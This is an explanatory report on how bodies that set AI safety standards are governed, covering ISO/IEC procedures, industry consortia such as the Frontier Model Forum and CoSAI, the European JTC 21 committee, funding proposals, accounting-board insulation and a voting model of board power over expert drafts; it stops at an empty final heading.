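# Governance of bodies that set AI safety standards: oversight, override and accountability

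## How AI safety standards are made and who decides

An AI safety standard is a document that sets out how developers should test, monitor or release AI systems to reduce harm. A committee of engineers, company staff, academics or officials usually drafts it, and then the organisation's board or members vote on whether to publish it. Similar processes, which are far older than AI, produced electrical codes, building codes and the protocols that run the internet.

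The expert group is the committee, working group or council that drafts a standard or recommends a decision on technical grounds. The governing board has final authority inside the organisation, usually including over its budget and appointments. Most disputes over who decides concern what the board may do when it dislikes the experts' draft or recommendation.

### What a standard is

Electropedia (2013), the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A company's own safety policy therefore does not qualify, because no recognised body has approved it. According to a note in the entry, standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. Few such results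 exist for frontier AI, the most capable general models. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of assessing these models. Models outgrow the benchmarks, results carry unreported uncertainty, and a certificate may describe a system that has since changed. People who write AI safety standards therefore have to rely more on their own judgment than people who write standards for electrical plugs, so it matters more who they are and who can overturn their decisions.

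A legislature or an agency can punish someone for breaking a law, but a standard from a private body binds nobody until a law, a contract or a large buyer requires it. People who work on standards sometimes use one term for both. HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, the glossary of the Croatian Standards Institute, groups standards, codes of practice and regulations under "normative document". A standard can also be enforced without becoming a law. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) gives the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. The article says these standards were not voluntary in practice because non-compliance meant blacklisting in the financial markets. It ends by claiming that a voluntary result is only a suggestion, not a standard. That is mistaken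 by Electropedia's definition, but it is a fair point about incentives, since a developer can ignore a voluntary test when it would delay a launch.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method of scoring. A benchmark for cyber capability might score a model by the share of simulated computer networks it breaks into. A standard could specify that benchmark, the number of attempts the model gets and what the developer must do at a given score. In an audit, someone who didn't do the work checks whether the developer followed the standard or its own policy. Nguyen and colleagues want these jobs to be structurally and financially separate. They propose that neutral funders pay for the specifications, AI companies pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a public-interest record run the evaluations. They worry that AI companies would otherwise pay for the rules that govern them.

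### One standard from proposal to revision

Suppose someone wants a standard for testing, before release, whether a model can break into computer networks. The steps described below follow *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the rulebook of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC, whose members are national standards bodies. A governing board is added where other organisations have one.

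At ISO/IEC, only a national body, a committee or its secretariat, the management, or an outside organisation with the closest grade of liaison status can propose a standard. A single AI company would have to work through its national body or an association. The committee's participating members then vote. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five of the members in favour, depending on the size of the committee, must promise to send experts. A proposal with unanimous support can therefore still fail if too few members commit experts. That is a real danger for a cyber test, because Nguyen and colleagues expect people who can test frontier capabilities properly to be the scarcest resource, and they see this expertise concentrating in private companies. Where only a few countries have the knowledge, the technical management board, which runs the committee system, can accept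 commitments from fewer members.

A project leader and the nominated experts write the working draft. They decide which attacks to simulate, whether testers switch off the model's safeguards, and what result should hold up a release. A member who wants no standard can block one by delay alone, because the central office automatically cancels a project that has not reached the final approval stage within 36 months. The committee may get one extension of up to a year. To counter stalling, the management board can instruct the secretariat to hand over the latest draft for publication as a Technical Specification, which ranks below a full standard.

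Once the experts have a draft they find acceptable, the secretariat circulates it to the whole committee for at least eight weeks of comment. The committee must respond to every comment but need not accept any. This repeats with new drafts until the chair judges that the members have reached consensus. In standards work, consensus means "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must try to reconcile conflicting views, but the agreement need not be unanimous.

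If the three developers with the strongest models repeatedly object to a threshold that their next releases would fail, the committee's leadership decides, case by case, whether they make up an important part of the interests concerned. Even if they do, they have no veto. Under the ISO/IEC rules, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve their opposition, but if it fails, it can record the opposition and proceed. Two participating members who disagree with the secretariat's plan for a draft can force a discussion at a meeting, but the leadership still judges whether there is consensus, so a chair can do much to help or hinder a standard before anyone votes on it.

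National bodies, not individual experts, vote on drafts. A draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members, and a vote against is not counted unless it comes with technical comments. If the final draft fails, it returns to the committee, which can rework it, publish it as a Technical Specification or cancel the project. Members casting a little over a third of the votes can therefore stop the cyber test at this stage if they give technical objections.

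Organisations differ most in how much power the board has over a finished draft. At ISO/IEC, the management boards set up and disband technical committees, appoint their chairs, approve their programmes of work and consider appeals, but a final draft that passes its vote is published without a board vote on the text. An ISO/IEC board that didn't want a cyber test would have to act early, by refusing to approve a committee scope that covered one. In other organisations, a governing board can approve, reject or change the experts' finished draft, or send it back for more work, and a simple majority of directors may be enough to block a draft that the experts took two years to agree.

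The central office has six weeks to correct errors in an approved final draft and publish it, and nobody may make technical changes. After publication, developers can decline to run the test unless a law or contract requires it.

Opponents who kept up their objections can still appeal, and so can supporters whose proposal the committee rejected. The ISO/IEC rules allow appeals against a subcommittee, a technical committee and the management board.

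Every standard also has a stability date. Before that date, the committee must receive a recommendation to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the standard, under a clause reproduced in guidance from the Japanese standards organisations (JISC/JSA, 2026). Reviewers should consider, among other things, whether the text is outdated. This review may be the most important step for a test of cyber capability, because models improve, and leaving an old, easy test in place weakens the standard even if no one votes to weaken it.

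### The bodies that write them

ISO is one of the voluntary standards organisations, private bodies whose standards are binding only when a law, contract or buyer requires them. The process described above suggests that these bodies are strong on procedure, but their weakness for safety purposes is that they give little say to anyone outside industry and the national bodies. An outside organisation in liaison with an ISO/IEC committee may comment, and the committee must treat its comments like a country's, but the organisation cannot vote.

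A multistakeholder body gives formal seats or votes to several interests, such as companies, governments, civil society and academics. The long-standing example is ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names, where businesses, non-commercial users and governments each have a recognised role in making policy. Brookings wants a similar arrangement for the conduct of AI companies, in which industry and civil society would write the standards and governments would oversee the process. Governments have begun to convene broadly similar groups. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported that the British government had started one with BCS, the professional body for computing, in the hope of building trust in AI.

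A safety council is a group that an AI developer sets up to advise or decide on the safety of its own models, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The council writes internal rules rather than standards, because outsiders have not agreed to them. But where no outside standard exists, a model has to meet those rules before release. Council members can be closer to the models than any outside committee, but they owe their positions to the company whose products they judge.

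### Why the experts and the board pull apart

Much of the standards work in AI so far concerns how products fit together. Brookings mentions the Model Context Protocol, which covers how models interact with outside tools, and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol, which covers how AI agents communicate. Nearly everyone gains from having such a standard, and people mostly disagree over whose version to adopt. A safety standard, by contrast, can prevent a particular company from launching a product. A standards body's expert group will know far more than its board about whether a model can break into a network, but the group answers to few people, and many of its members may work for the companies that the standard would constrain. The board is responsible for the whole organisation, including its funding, reputation and relations with governments, which gives it commercial and political reasons to soften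 advice that its experts think sound.

Experts should not have the final say on every question. The finding that a model broke into 30 per cent of the simulated networks is a technical claim, and a director with no background in security has little justification for changing it. But whether 30 per cent is too much for release depends on who would bear the harm, the effects of delay and how much risk the public will accept. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said in December that AI raises deep questions which "cannot be left to technologists alone", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues argue that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and left jobs, privacy and inequality unexamined. A board that sends back a cyber test because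 it is too narrow may be doing its job, but a board protecting a sponsor's launch date can give the same reason.

People often confuse oversight, override and accountability, so it helps to define them separately. Oversight means that someone can see the test results, read the minutes and ask questions. Override is a decision by a board or an executive to reject the expert group's recommendation, change it or act without it. Accountability means that whoever made a decision must answer for it to someone who can impose consequences, such as dismissal, a penalty or loss of authority.

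Oversight, override and accountability can each exist without the others. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that relies on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it a self-regulatory framework. An auditor under such an accord could find that executives had released a model against their own safety team's advice. That would be oversight of an override, but the executives would face no penalty under the accord because its commitments are only morally binding.

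These questions are urgent in late 2026 because companies and governments are now building the institutions. OpenAI said on 15 September that the largest AI companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Its enforcement powers were still undefined when Stan (2026) wrote *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared proposals from the heads of the three companies and found that all favour outside testing but disagree on whether government alone should have the final say. Six countries and ten AI companies have promised to develop and follow common technical standards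 under a declaration known as the Paris call. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how the promises would be enforced. The White House accord has the nearest deadlines. Its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

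## Who appoints, pays and removes the people who decide

A company that hires an auditor under the White House accord can presumably hire a different one next time, and the auditor will know that. Experts who write standards can be in the same position. Before a governing board votes on a draft, someone has decided who writes it, how long they serve, who pays for the work and what happens to people who give unwelcome advice. A board that controls all of these decisions may never need to override its experts, because it can avoid appointing anyone who would disagree.

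### How a board can shape advice before a vote

An insulation rule bars a standards body's governing board from deciding technical content, but the board can still influence that content without breaking the rule if it controls the experts' appointments, terms or budget. Suppose the body asks nine experts to write a test of whether a model can break into computer networks. If the board chooses the experts, it can pick people who already believe that only a very high score should delay a release. If their terms last one year, it can replace the strict ones when the year ends. If it sets the budget, it can refuse to pay for the computing time that a harder version of the test would need, so the experts have to settle for an easier one.

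Fixed terms give experts some protection, but only if the board cannot end them early. Allowing removal only for cause, such as misconduct or failure to do the job, also helps if someone outside the board judges whether the cause exists. Long terms can leave a body with outdated expertise, particularly in AI, where a person who understood the best models in 2022 may not understand those of 2026. Staggered appointments are a reasonable compromise because a new board majority has to wait several years before it can replace the whole group.

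An expert's employer can sometimes end the appointment too. Under the LF AI & Data Foundation's *Election Process and Guidelines* (2024), which govern a Linux Foundation body for open-source AI, an elected officer who leaves her company should give up the role. The rule makes sense where seats belong to companies rather than people, but it also lets a company that dislikes how its employee chairs a committee remove her as chair by dismissing her.

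A board can defend a budget cut more easily than a dismissal, because it can blame the cut on a bad financial year. A body that depends on voluntary membership fees can also lose a paying member over one strict draft, and its staff will usually expect this while they are writing it.

Conflict-of-interest rules range from requiring experts to disclose their employers and clients to barring AI company employees from joining. A middle option is to let company staff join the discussion but not vote on a threshold that their employer's next model would have to meet. Reserved seats guarantee a place for an interest such as consumers or small firms. Their value depends on whether they carry a vote and who fills them, since a board that fills the consumer seat itself can choose a consumer who will demand little of it.

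### Board seats and technical decisions in the AI consortia

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to identify best practices for the safety of the most capable models. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each member firm, and four of the six have job titles in policy or global affairs. To get a seat, a firm must pay fees and show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and that it has a record on safety. No charity or consumer group could meet these requirements. Members' fees fund the Forum, which had revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year. If the six firms paid equal amounts, one departure would cut its income by a sixth.

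Outside specialists take part in the Forum's technical work. Its group on biological risks met every two months with biosafety experts from inside and outside the member companies, and their discussions contributed to three briefs on evaluations, reporting and danger thresholds. But one brief sets out an emerging industry consensus and another reflects the member companies' preliminary thinking, so the outside experts seem to have advised the companies rather than shared in their decisions.

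The founders of the Frontier Model Forum said in their launch text, *Our purpose*, that they would establish a charter and an advisory board with a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives. In September 2024 the Forum's *Our mission* page still promised a global advisory board. The annual report lists no such board, and by September 2026 the *Our mission* page no longer mentioned one. The page names an executive director and an operating board of member representatives, but it contains no rules on terms, removal or votes, or on whether the operating board can overrule a working group.

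The rules of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) are much easier to find. CoSAI is a project of OASIS Open, a standards organisation, and works on protecting AI systems from theft and tampering. Its *CoSAI Charter* (2024) covers only its purpose and scope. OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022) govern seats and votes, and under them every sponsor may appoint one voting member of the governing board.

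Sponsors pay for seats at the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), but a higher fee does not buy more votes. CoSAI's *Join us* page lists annual fees of $2,600 for a firm with fewer than ten employees, $31,500 for a general sponsor with 2,000 or more, and $70,000 for a Premier sponsor. The smallest firm has the same right to one vote as Meta, which became a Premier sponsor in February 2026 (OASIS Open, *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor*, 2026). Premier sponsors can, however, direct up to $20,000 of their dues to a service or activity of their choice if the board agrees (OASIS Open, *Join an Open Project*).

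CoSAI's board creates its expert group, the Technical Steering Committee, by resolution and decides how people join it. The committee elects or appoints one voting member of the board. CoSAI has more than 40 partner organisations, and if 40 sponsors took up their board seats, the committee would have one board vote in 41. Many of the same companies would be represented on both the board and the committee, because sponsorship also brings representation on the committee, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Mission and Scope* page. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee* (2024) reported that employees of IBM and Anthropic led the committee when it started work in October 2024.

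The committee advises, but only the board can approve a release or a specification, and it may not delegate that approval. The board can also remove a maintainer, one of the editors of the technical text, at any time for failing to perform. The board itself decides whether the maintainer has failed, and it only has to notify the maintainer and the technical committee. A maintainer who kept defending a text that most sponsors disliked would have very little protection.

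A dismissed maintainer could still publish the rejected draft elsewhere. Under the OASIS Open rules, nobody may delete a contribution, discussions stay in a public archive, and everything carries an open licence. Anyone could then compare the draft with the version the board approved. But she could not use the coalition's name, which gives a standard most of its authority.

The Linux Foundation's AI bodies tie influence more closely to what members pay. At the LF AI & Data Foundation, ordinary members have seats on the governing board, but only Premier members can supply its chair and treasurer. The technical council is more open because representatives of the foundation's graduated projects vote in its elections alongside Premier members. Developers can therefore earn a vote by building software that the foundation accepts as mature. The council's chair also votes in board elections. All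 elected terms last one year. The guidelines cover only elections and do not specify whether the board can reverse the council's decisions.

The Agentic AI Foundation, a newer Linux Foundation body, listed up to eight Platinum memberships in December 2025, at $350,000 a year for companies that already belonged to the Linux Foundation and $370,000 for others. Approved universities and non-profits could join for free, but without a vote or board representation. A university could buy a vote at CoSAI but could not join the Frontier Model Forum.

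### Company staff on the European committee

More is known about who sits on standards committees in Europe, where the stakes are also higher. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, run a joint committee, JTC 21, which is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission accepts such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's participants, though.

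For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct the list of people involved in the committee. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others whom colleagues' posts or conference profiles described as involved. They found 143 people, of whom 54 represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies (together 55 per cent). Another 23 came from academia and think tanks (16 per cent) and 13 from civil society (9 per cent). Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies, including four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM.

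The count is a large sample but probably somewhat biased. The Commission told the researchers that more than 200 experts were involved, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the number at more than 300, so the researchers may have found fewer than half. Consultants have an obvious reason to advertise their membership to clients, and civil servants have much less, although the researchers saw no reason to expect a bias in what people report about themselves.

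The European Commission has given two different answers on whether industry holds a majority among the experts. In January 2025 it acknowledged to the researchers that industry was still the majority and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. In February 2026, replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no response rate or breakdown.

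Both figures could be accurate, because the result depends heavily on how consultants are classified. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them as corporate, which put the corporate share of the 143 people at 55 per cent. If consultants are instead counted as independent because they tick that box on a questionnaire, the share falls to 38 per cent. Classifying a consultant reliably requires knowing who pays them. People involved in the process told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office, and consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interest they represent.

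Some national standards bodies publish lists of their members, which are better evidence than LinkedIn. The people listed also have more power over the final text, because national delegations vote on it and individual experts do not. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 89 members on the British committee, of whom over half came from industry and two from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry. In France, more than half came from industry and 4 per cent from civil society. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One expert described an apparent consensus among people from seven countries who all turned out to have the same line manager. The anecdote is anonymous, but a named former staff member of the European Consumer Organisation described a similar pattern.

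The Commission defends including companies on the grounds that they have the expertise to turn legal requirements into technical ones and are the main users of the result. This is a good argument for including them. Members of the Commission's own expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission says that if JTC 21 adopted this rule, companies that provide AI systems could not take part.

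But Corporate Europe Observatory also made the milder request that experts' affiliations be public and that consultants name their clients. The need for expertise doesn't justify refusing this, because a Microsoft engineer knows just as much about AI when her employer is disclosed. On publishing the committee's composition, the European Commission replied only that someone would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC. The organisations' code of conduct currently bars participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, wrote in a letter dated 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that important issues remained, and asked for a meeting on whether the Commission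 has legal means to require more openness.

It is harder to show that the mix of members changed a standard. The strongest example is a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt it. A Microsoft employee had edited both the standard and the European project. The standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, so adopting it would have let a company weigh people's rights against its own profit. The same expert said nobody had challenged this at the international level, where company staff are even more dominant.

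The European experts challenged the international standard and, after a dispute that took more than a year, agreed to go through its text line by line. The Commission also judged the standard unsuitable for the AI Act. So a company-heavy committee seems to have shaped the starting text, and a more mixed one stopped Europe from adopting it whole. But the international standard was designed before the AI Act and for a different purpose, which could explain the mismatch without company influence.

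Reserved places may have helped make the European committee's membership more mixed. EU law guarantees representation to small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers through four accredited organisations. Although these organisations cannot vote, the small-business organisation convenes the working group on risk management and quality management, and the trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. Most of their money comes from the EU, which gives the four an average of about €4.2 million a year in total for all their standards work. Only €366,000 of that goes to the trade unions. These grants free the organisations from relying on company money but make them depend on the Commission, which also decides whether to accept the standards.

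### Neutral money for the rules and company money for the tools

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy published their proposal in July 2026, when the White House was reviewing a plan for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American brokers. They compare evaluators funded by the companies under evaluation to credit rating agencies. A company that wants to sell bonds pays an agency to rate them, and an agency that gives harsh ratings risks losing the customer. This arrangement, known as issuer-pays, damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

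The comparison with credit-rating agencies fits a voluntary body better than one funded by compulsory fees. A bond issuer can take its business to another agency, and an unhappy member of a voluntary body, such as the one that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning, could leave and stop paying. If every AI developer had to pay one body a fixed fee whatever its test results, none could shop around for a better score. The pressure would then move from individual results to the rules, since all the companies would prefer a test that they can all pass.

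A public majority on the board may not solve this. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry representatives, but Nguyen and colleagues point to concerns about "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from public priorities. A professor who joined with no ties to AI companies could accept a research grant from one in her second year and a consulting contract in her third, and still count as a public member. A body could limit this by checking interests every year instead of only on appointment, and by barring members from industry jobs for a time after they leave. Nguyen and colleagues also want conflict rules for evaluators, so that people treat testing as a profession and not as a step towards a job at an AI company.

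Their main remedy is to have neutral funders pay for the specifications and AI companies pay only for the shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium. Institutions such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology would run the evaluations together. The split would probably end the most direct pressure, in which a company threatens to stop paying the people who write its rules, but it would do less about the other ways companies influence the result.

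The proposal does not identify the neutral funders. A government could pay, but it could also cut the budget after a finding it disliked. A philanthropist could pay, but one whose fortune consists of technology shares is not obviously neutral. The amounts look manageable if the European grants are any guide. Salaries would raise the cost, because people who can write a good test for a frontier model can usually earn far more at the company that built it.

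Independent funding also depends on the survival of the organisation that manages the money. In 2023, AI companies and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research programme managed by a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute. In June 2025 the institute announced that it would wind down, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. That November, the fund awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. Nothing in the topics, which included biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents, suggests that the companies steered the grants towards easy subjects. But a board of AI company employees now oversees a fund meant to support independent evaluation of AI models, although nobody decided to make it less independent.

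A bigger difficulty is that funding a standards body independently does not make its experts independent. Experts on JTC 21 typically cover their own travel and hotel costs, and an employer who pays for an expert's time is funding the specification even if the standards body receives no money. Nguyen and colleagues write that "no dollar generated by an AI company should influence the process". Read strictly, this would exclude every company employee, which again raises the Commission's objection that the committee would lose the knowledge it needs. A workable version might let company engineers submit data, comment on drafts and answer questions, while people without company ties write the text and set the thresholds. The writers would still rely on companies for facts they could not easily check.

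Rules and tools are also harder to separate than the split requires. Suppose neutral experts decide that a developer must delay a model that breaks into at least 30 per cent of the simulated networks. Whoever builds those networks could move the same model from 35 per cent to 25 through small choices about how well they are defended. If companies fund the builders, they could influence the result without changing the specification. The specification writers would therefore need the power to inspect and reject the tools, and engineers of their own to do so.

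Evaluators also need access to the models. Companies currently grant it at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, so an evaluator with secure funding may still have nothing to test. Nguyen and colleagues propose putting several years of funding and model access, including access to models that a company uses only internally, into the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. A company could still withdraw openly, and whether it would do so depends on the penalties that the agreement or the law imposes.

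The proposal also reserves seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations. It does not specify who would choose the people in those seats, how long they would serve or who could dismiss them. If a board with close ties to the industry made all three decisions, the companies would keep much of the influence that separate funding is meant to remove.

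## What a governing board may do with an expert recommendation

Even if a governing board lets its experts work without interference on a test of whether a model can break into computer networks, it must still decide what to do with their draft. The rules for that decision determine whose text becomes the standard and affect what the experts bother to submit.

### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

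| What the board may do | Who writes the final text | If the two sides never agree |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on technical content (insulation) | The experts | The experts' text becomes the standard |
| Give advice | The experts | The experts' text becomes the standard despite the board's objections |
| Accept or reject | The experts | The existing rule stays, or there is still no rule |
| Accept, reject or remand | The experts, after more work | The existing rule stays while the draft goes back and forth |
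| Amend | The board | The board's version becomes the standard, provided the experts sent a draft |
| Act without a recommendation | The board | The board's version becomes the standard |

One organisation can use several of these powers. The IFRS Foundation, which produces international accounting standards, has a governing board of trustees and a technical board, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Another group of experts, the Interpretations Committee, answers narrow questions about applying a standard, and its formal answers need the IASB's approval. Under the Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2026), the IASB votes on a final interpretation as the committee submitted it. The IASB may edit the wording or change the effective date, but not the substance. If it does not approve the text, it must give the committee its reasons, and it then decides whether to send the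 matter back, consider it further or drop it.

The IASB has more power over a draft interpretation than over a final one. Four members can stop a draft's release by objecting, and the IASB may then publish it with amendments. The difference is sensible because the public can still comment on changes to a draft, but not on late changes to the final text.

Some boards can remand a draft, or send it back to the experts, as the US energy regulator can with electricity reliability standards. This power adds less than it seems to, because a board that can reject a draft can also tell the experts what it would accept. Its main use is to let a project continue, but a board can also block a draft by remanding it repeatedly, without voting against it. If a body combined remand with a deadline like ISO/IEC's 36 months, a few remands could be enough to end work on a cyber test. Voting thresholds can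 also limit a board's power, as at ICANN, whose board can reject some policy recommendations only by a supermajority.

A board that can only amend expert recommendations cannot act until it receives one. Experts who expect the board to remove the substance of their draft may decide not to finish it, which leaves the existing rule in place. A board that can act without a recommendation does not need the experts in order to act, so they become advisers it can ignore. For example, a chief executive has this power if they can release a model despite the safety council's objections.

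### Insulation in accounting

A change in an accounting rule can reduce a company's reported profit, so companies have good reason to lobby whoever controls the wording of the rules. Accounting bodies have responded by separating the people who control the money from the people who write the standards.

Under the IFRS Foundation's *Constitution* (2021), which was still in force in August 2026, the 22 trustees appoint the IASB's members, set their contracts and approve the budget. They can also dismiss a member for poor performance, misbehaviour, incapacity or breach of contract. But the trustees "shall be excluded from involvement in technical matters", for which the IASB has complete responsibility. They review the IASB's agenda every year and can advise on it, but they cannot determine it. The same rules apply to the Foundation's second technical board, which writes sustainability standards.

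A committee of the trustees checks whether the IASB has followed the required steps, such as debating proposals in public and inviting comments on a draft. If someone complains about the process for an unfinished standard, the IASB cannot complete that phase of the project until the trustees or their committee have dealt with the complaint. The trustees can order the IASB to remedy a breach, but they may not use their concerns about a technical conclusion as evidence that a breach occurred. A breach also does not invalidate a standard that the IASB has already issued. An opponent of a standard could therefore use a complaint to delay it, but not to change its content.

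If the trustees and the IASB cannot resolve a disagreement, the IASB's text stands. The trustees can wait for members' terms to end, but a first term lasts five years and a member can serve for up to ten. They can also change the structure of the technical boards. In an August consultation document, the IFRS Foundation (2026) announced that the trustees had decided to shrink both boards gradually from their normal 14 members, and expected each to have 10 from 2028. The trustees gave financial sustainability as one reason.

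The trustees also proposed new voting rules. A board of 10 currently needs eight votes to issue a standard, so three members can block it. The proposal would lower the threshold to a simple majority plus one, or seven votes, so blocking a standard would take four members. The trustees point out that boards of 12 to 14 already use this margin, and nothing in the document suggests that they want a particular accounting result. Still, they would be making every future standard harder to block without discussing the content of any of them. Comments are open until 16 November 2026.

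In the United States, the Financial Accounting Foundation (FAF) has a similar relationship with the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which has written accounting standards for non-governmental organisations since 1973, according to FASB's *Rules of Procedure*. The FAF's trustees appoint the FASB's members and approve its budget. *What is the role of the FAF?*, an undated article from the trustees' side, says the by-laws bar them from any role in setting technical standards. The FAF's *Request for Comments on Proposed Changes to Oversight, Structure, and Operations*, which followed a review begun in 2007, also describes the trustees as overseeing and funding the FASB but not directing its standard-setting.

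The trustees of the Financial Accounting Foundation have nevertheless changed the FASB's structure several times. The Foundation (2002) announced that they had replaced the FASB's supermajority rule with a simple majority to make the FASB more efficient. In 2008, CFO magazine reported that the trustees had voted in a closed session to reduce the FASB's size and let its chair set the agenda after consultation. IAS Plus' *FAF approves change to FASB/GASB agenda-setting process and reappointment of Marc Siegel* (2013) reported that they had withdrawn the chair's power over the agenda and required a majority vote of the FASB at a public meeting instead. Insulating experts from a governing board therefore protects the text of a standard much better than it protects the experts' arrangements for producing one.

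Since the trustees cannot correct an accounting conclusion, outsiders need some way to judge it. The IASB normally publishes each standard with a basis for conclusions, which explains its decisions and responds to public comments. Any member who votes against a standard must explain why, and the IASB publishes that dissent too. A member cannot dissent from only part of a standard, and the IFRS Foundation describes the hurdle to dissenting as deliberately high. A standard without dissents may therefore contain paragraphs that several members disliked. The Interpretations Committee does not publish its members' dissents, but the IASB receives a paper with the number of objectors and their reasons before it votes.

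FASAB, the board that sets accounting standards for the US federal government, goes a little further. Under its *Rules of Procedure* (2026), a final document names the members who dissented or abstained, and generally includes the dissenters' reasons. An AI standards body could do the same. If three of nine experts thought a cyber test was too easy, their published reasons would help a later committee revise it and make it harder for the body to claim that nobody had foreseen the problem.

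Copying the rest of the accounting model would be riskier. The Foundation pays full-time IASB members, who must leave their previous employers and may not keep a right to return. Experts on AI committees often keep their company jobs, so insulating such a committee from the board would protect their employers as much as it protected the experts. It would also leave the experts to decide how much risk the public should accept. The IASB makes comparable judgments about whether better information for investors justifies the cost to companies, but a bad accounting rule is much less likely to cause deaths.

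### What experts can obtain from a board that cannot amend

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) how much power comes from making a proposal that others can only accept or refuse. In their model, officials who want a large budget propose an amount of spending, and voters must either approve it or accept a default amount. The same reasoning applies to a standards body.

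Suppose the strictness of a cyber test runs from 0 to 100. The existing rule is 20, the experts want 80, and the board's median member wants 40. The median member has equal numbers of directors on either side, so under simple majority voting a proposal passes if this member prefers it to the existing rule. The outcome follows in a few steps:

1. The existing rule is 20 points from the median member's ideal, since 40 − 20 = 20.
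2. The median member will therefore accept any rule within 20 points of 40, which means anything from 20 to 60.
3. The experts want 80, so they propose the strictest rule in that range, which is 60.
4. The board can only accept or reject it. The median member finds 60 exactly as bad as 20, and the model assumes that a tie goes to the proposal. (If it didn't, the experts could propose 59.)

If the board can amend, the median member moves the draft to 40, and no majority will move it anywhere else. The experts still gain by sending a draft, because 40 is closer to 80 than 20 is, but the result is 20 points further from 80 than it would be if the board could not amend.

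When the existing rule is laxer than the board wants and the experts want something stricter, the strictest rule the experts can obtain is twice the board's ideal minus the existing rule. This maximum is higher when the existing rule is laxer. If the experts want a rule below the maximum, they can obtain it. In the table below, the board always wants 40 and the experts always want 80.

| Existing rule | Board can accept or reject | Board can amend | Board can act alone |
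|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rule) | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 35 | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

Experts have the most power when no rule exists, because a board that wants some rule will accept a very strict one rather than have none. New bodies for frontier AI would often start in this position. If there is already a rule with a strictness of 60, the experts cannot get a stricter one past the board, and they won't send a draft that the board could cut to 40. The rule therefore stays at 60 unless the board can act without a recommendation from the experts.

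The model depends on several assumptions. It treats strictness as a single scale, although a real draft also covers which attacks to simulate and who runs the test. Each director cares only about how far a rule is from his or her ideal, so he or she dislikes a rule that is 20 points too strict as much as one 20 points too lax. The experts act as one, know what the median director wants, and make a single offer. If the board rejects it, the existing rule stays.

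The least realistic assumption is probably that the experts know the board's preferences. Suppose they think the median member is equally likely to want 35 or 40. A member who wants 35 would accept nothing above 50, so a proposal of 60 has an even chance of failing and leaving the rule at 20. On average, proposing 60 leaves the experts 40 points short of what they want. A proposal of 50 passes either way and leaves them 30 points short, so they should propose 50 instead.

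Remand also weakens the experts' position, because the board can refuse 60 and wait for a better offer. The outcome then depends on which side needs a decision sooner. A board facing a government deadline might accept 60, while experts who believe a dangerous model is about to launch might settle for 45.

### Why a board might give up the power to amend

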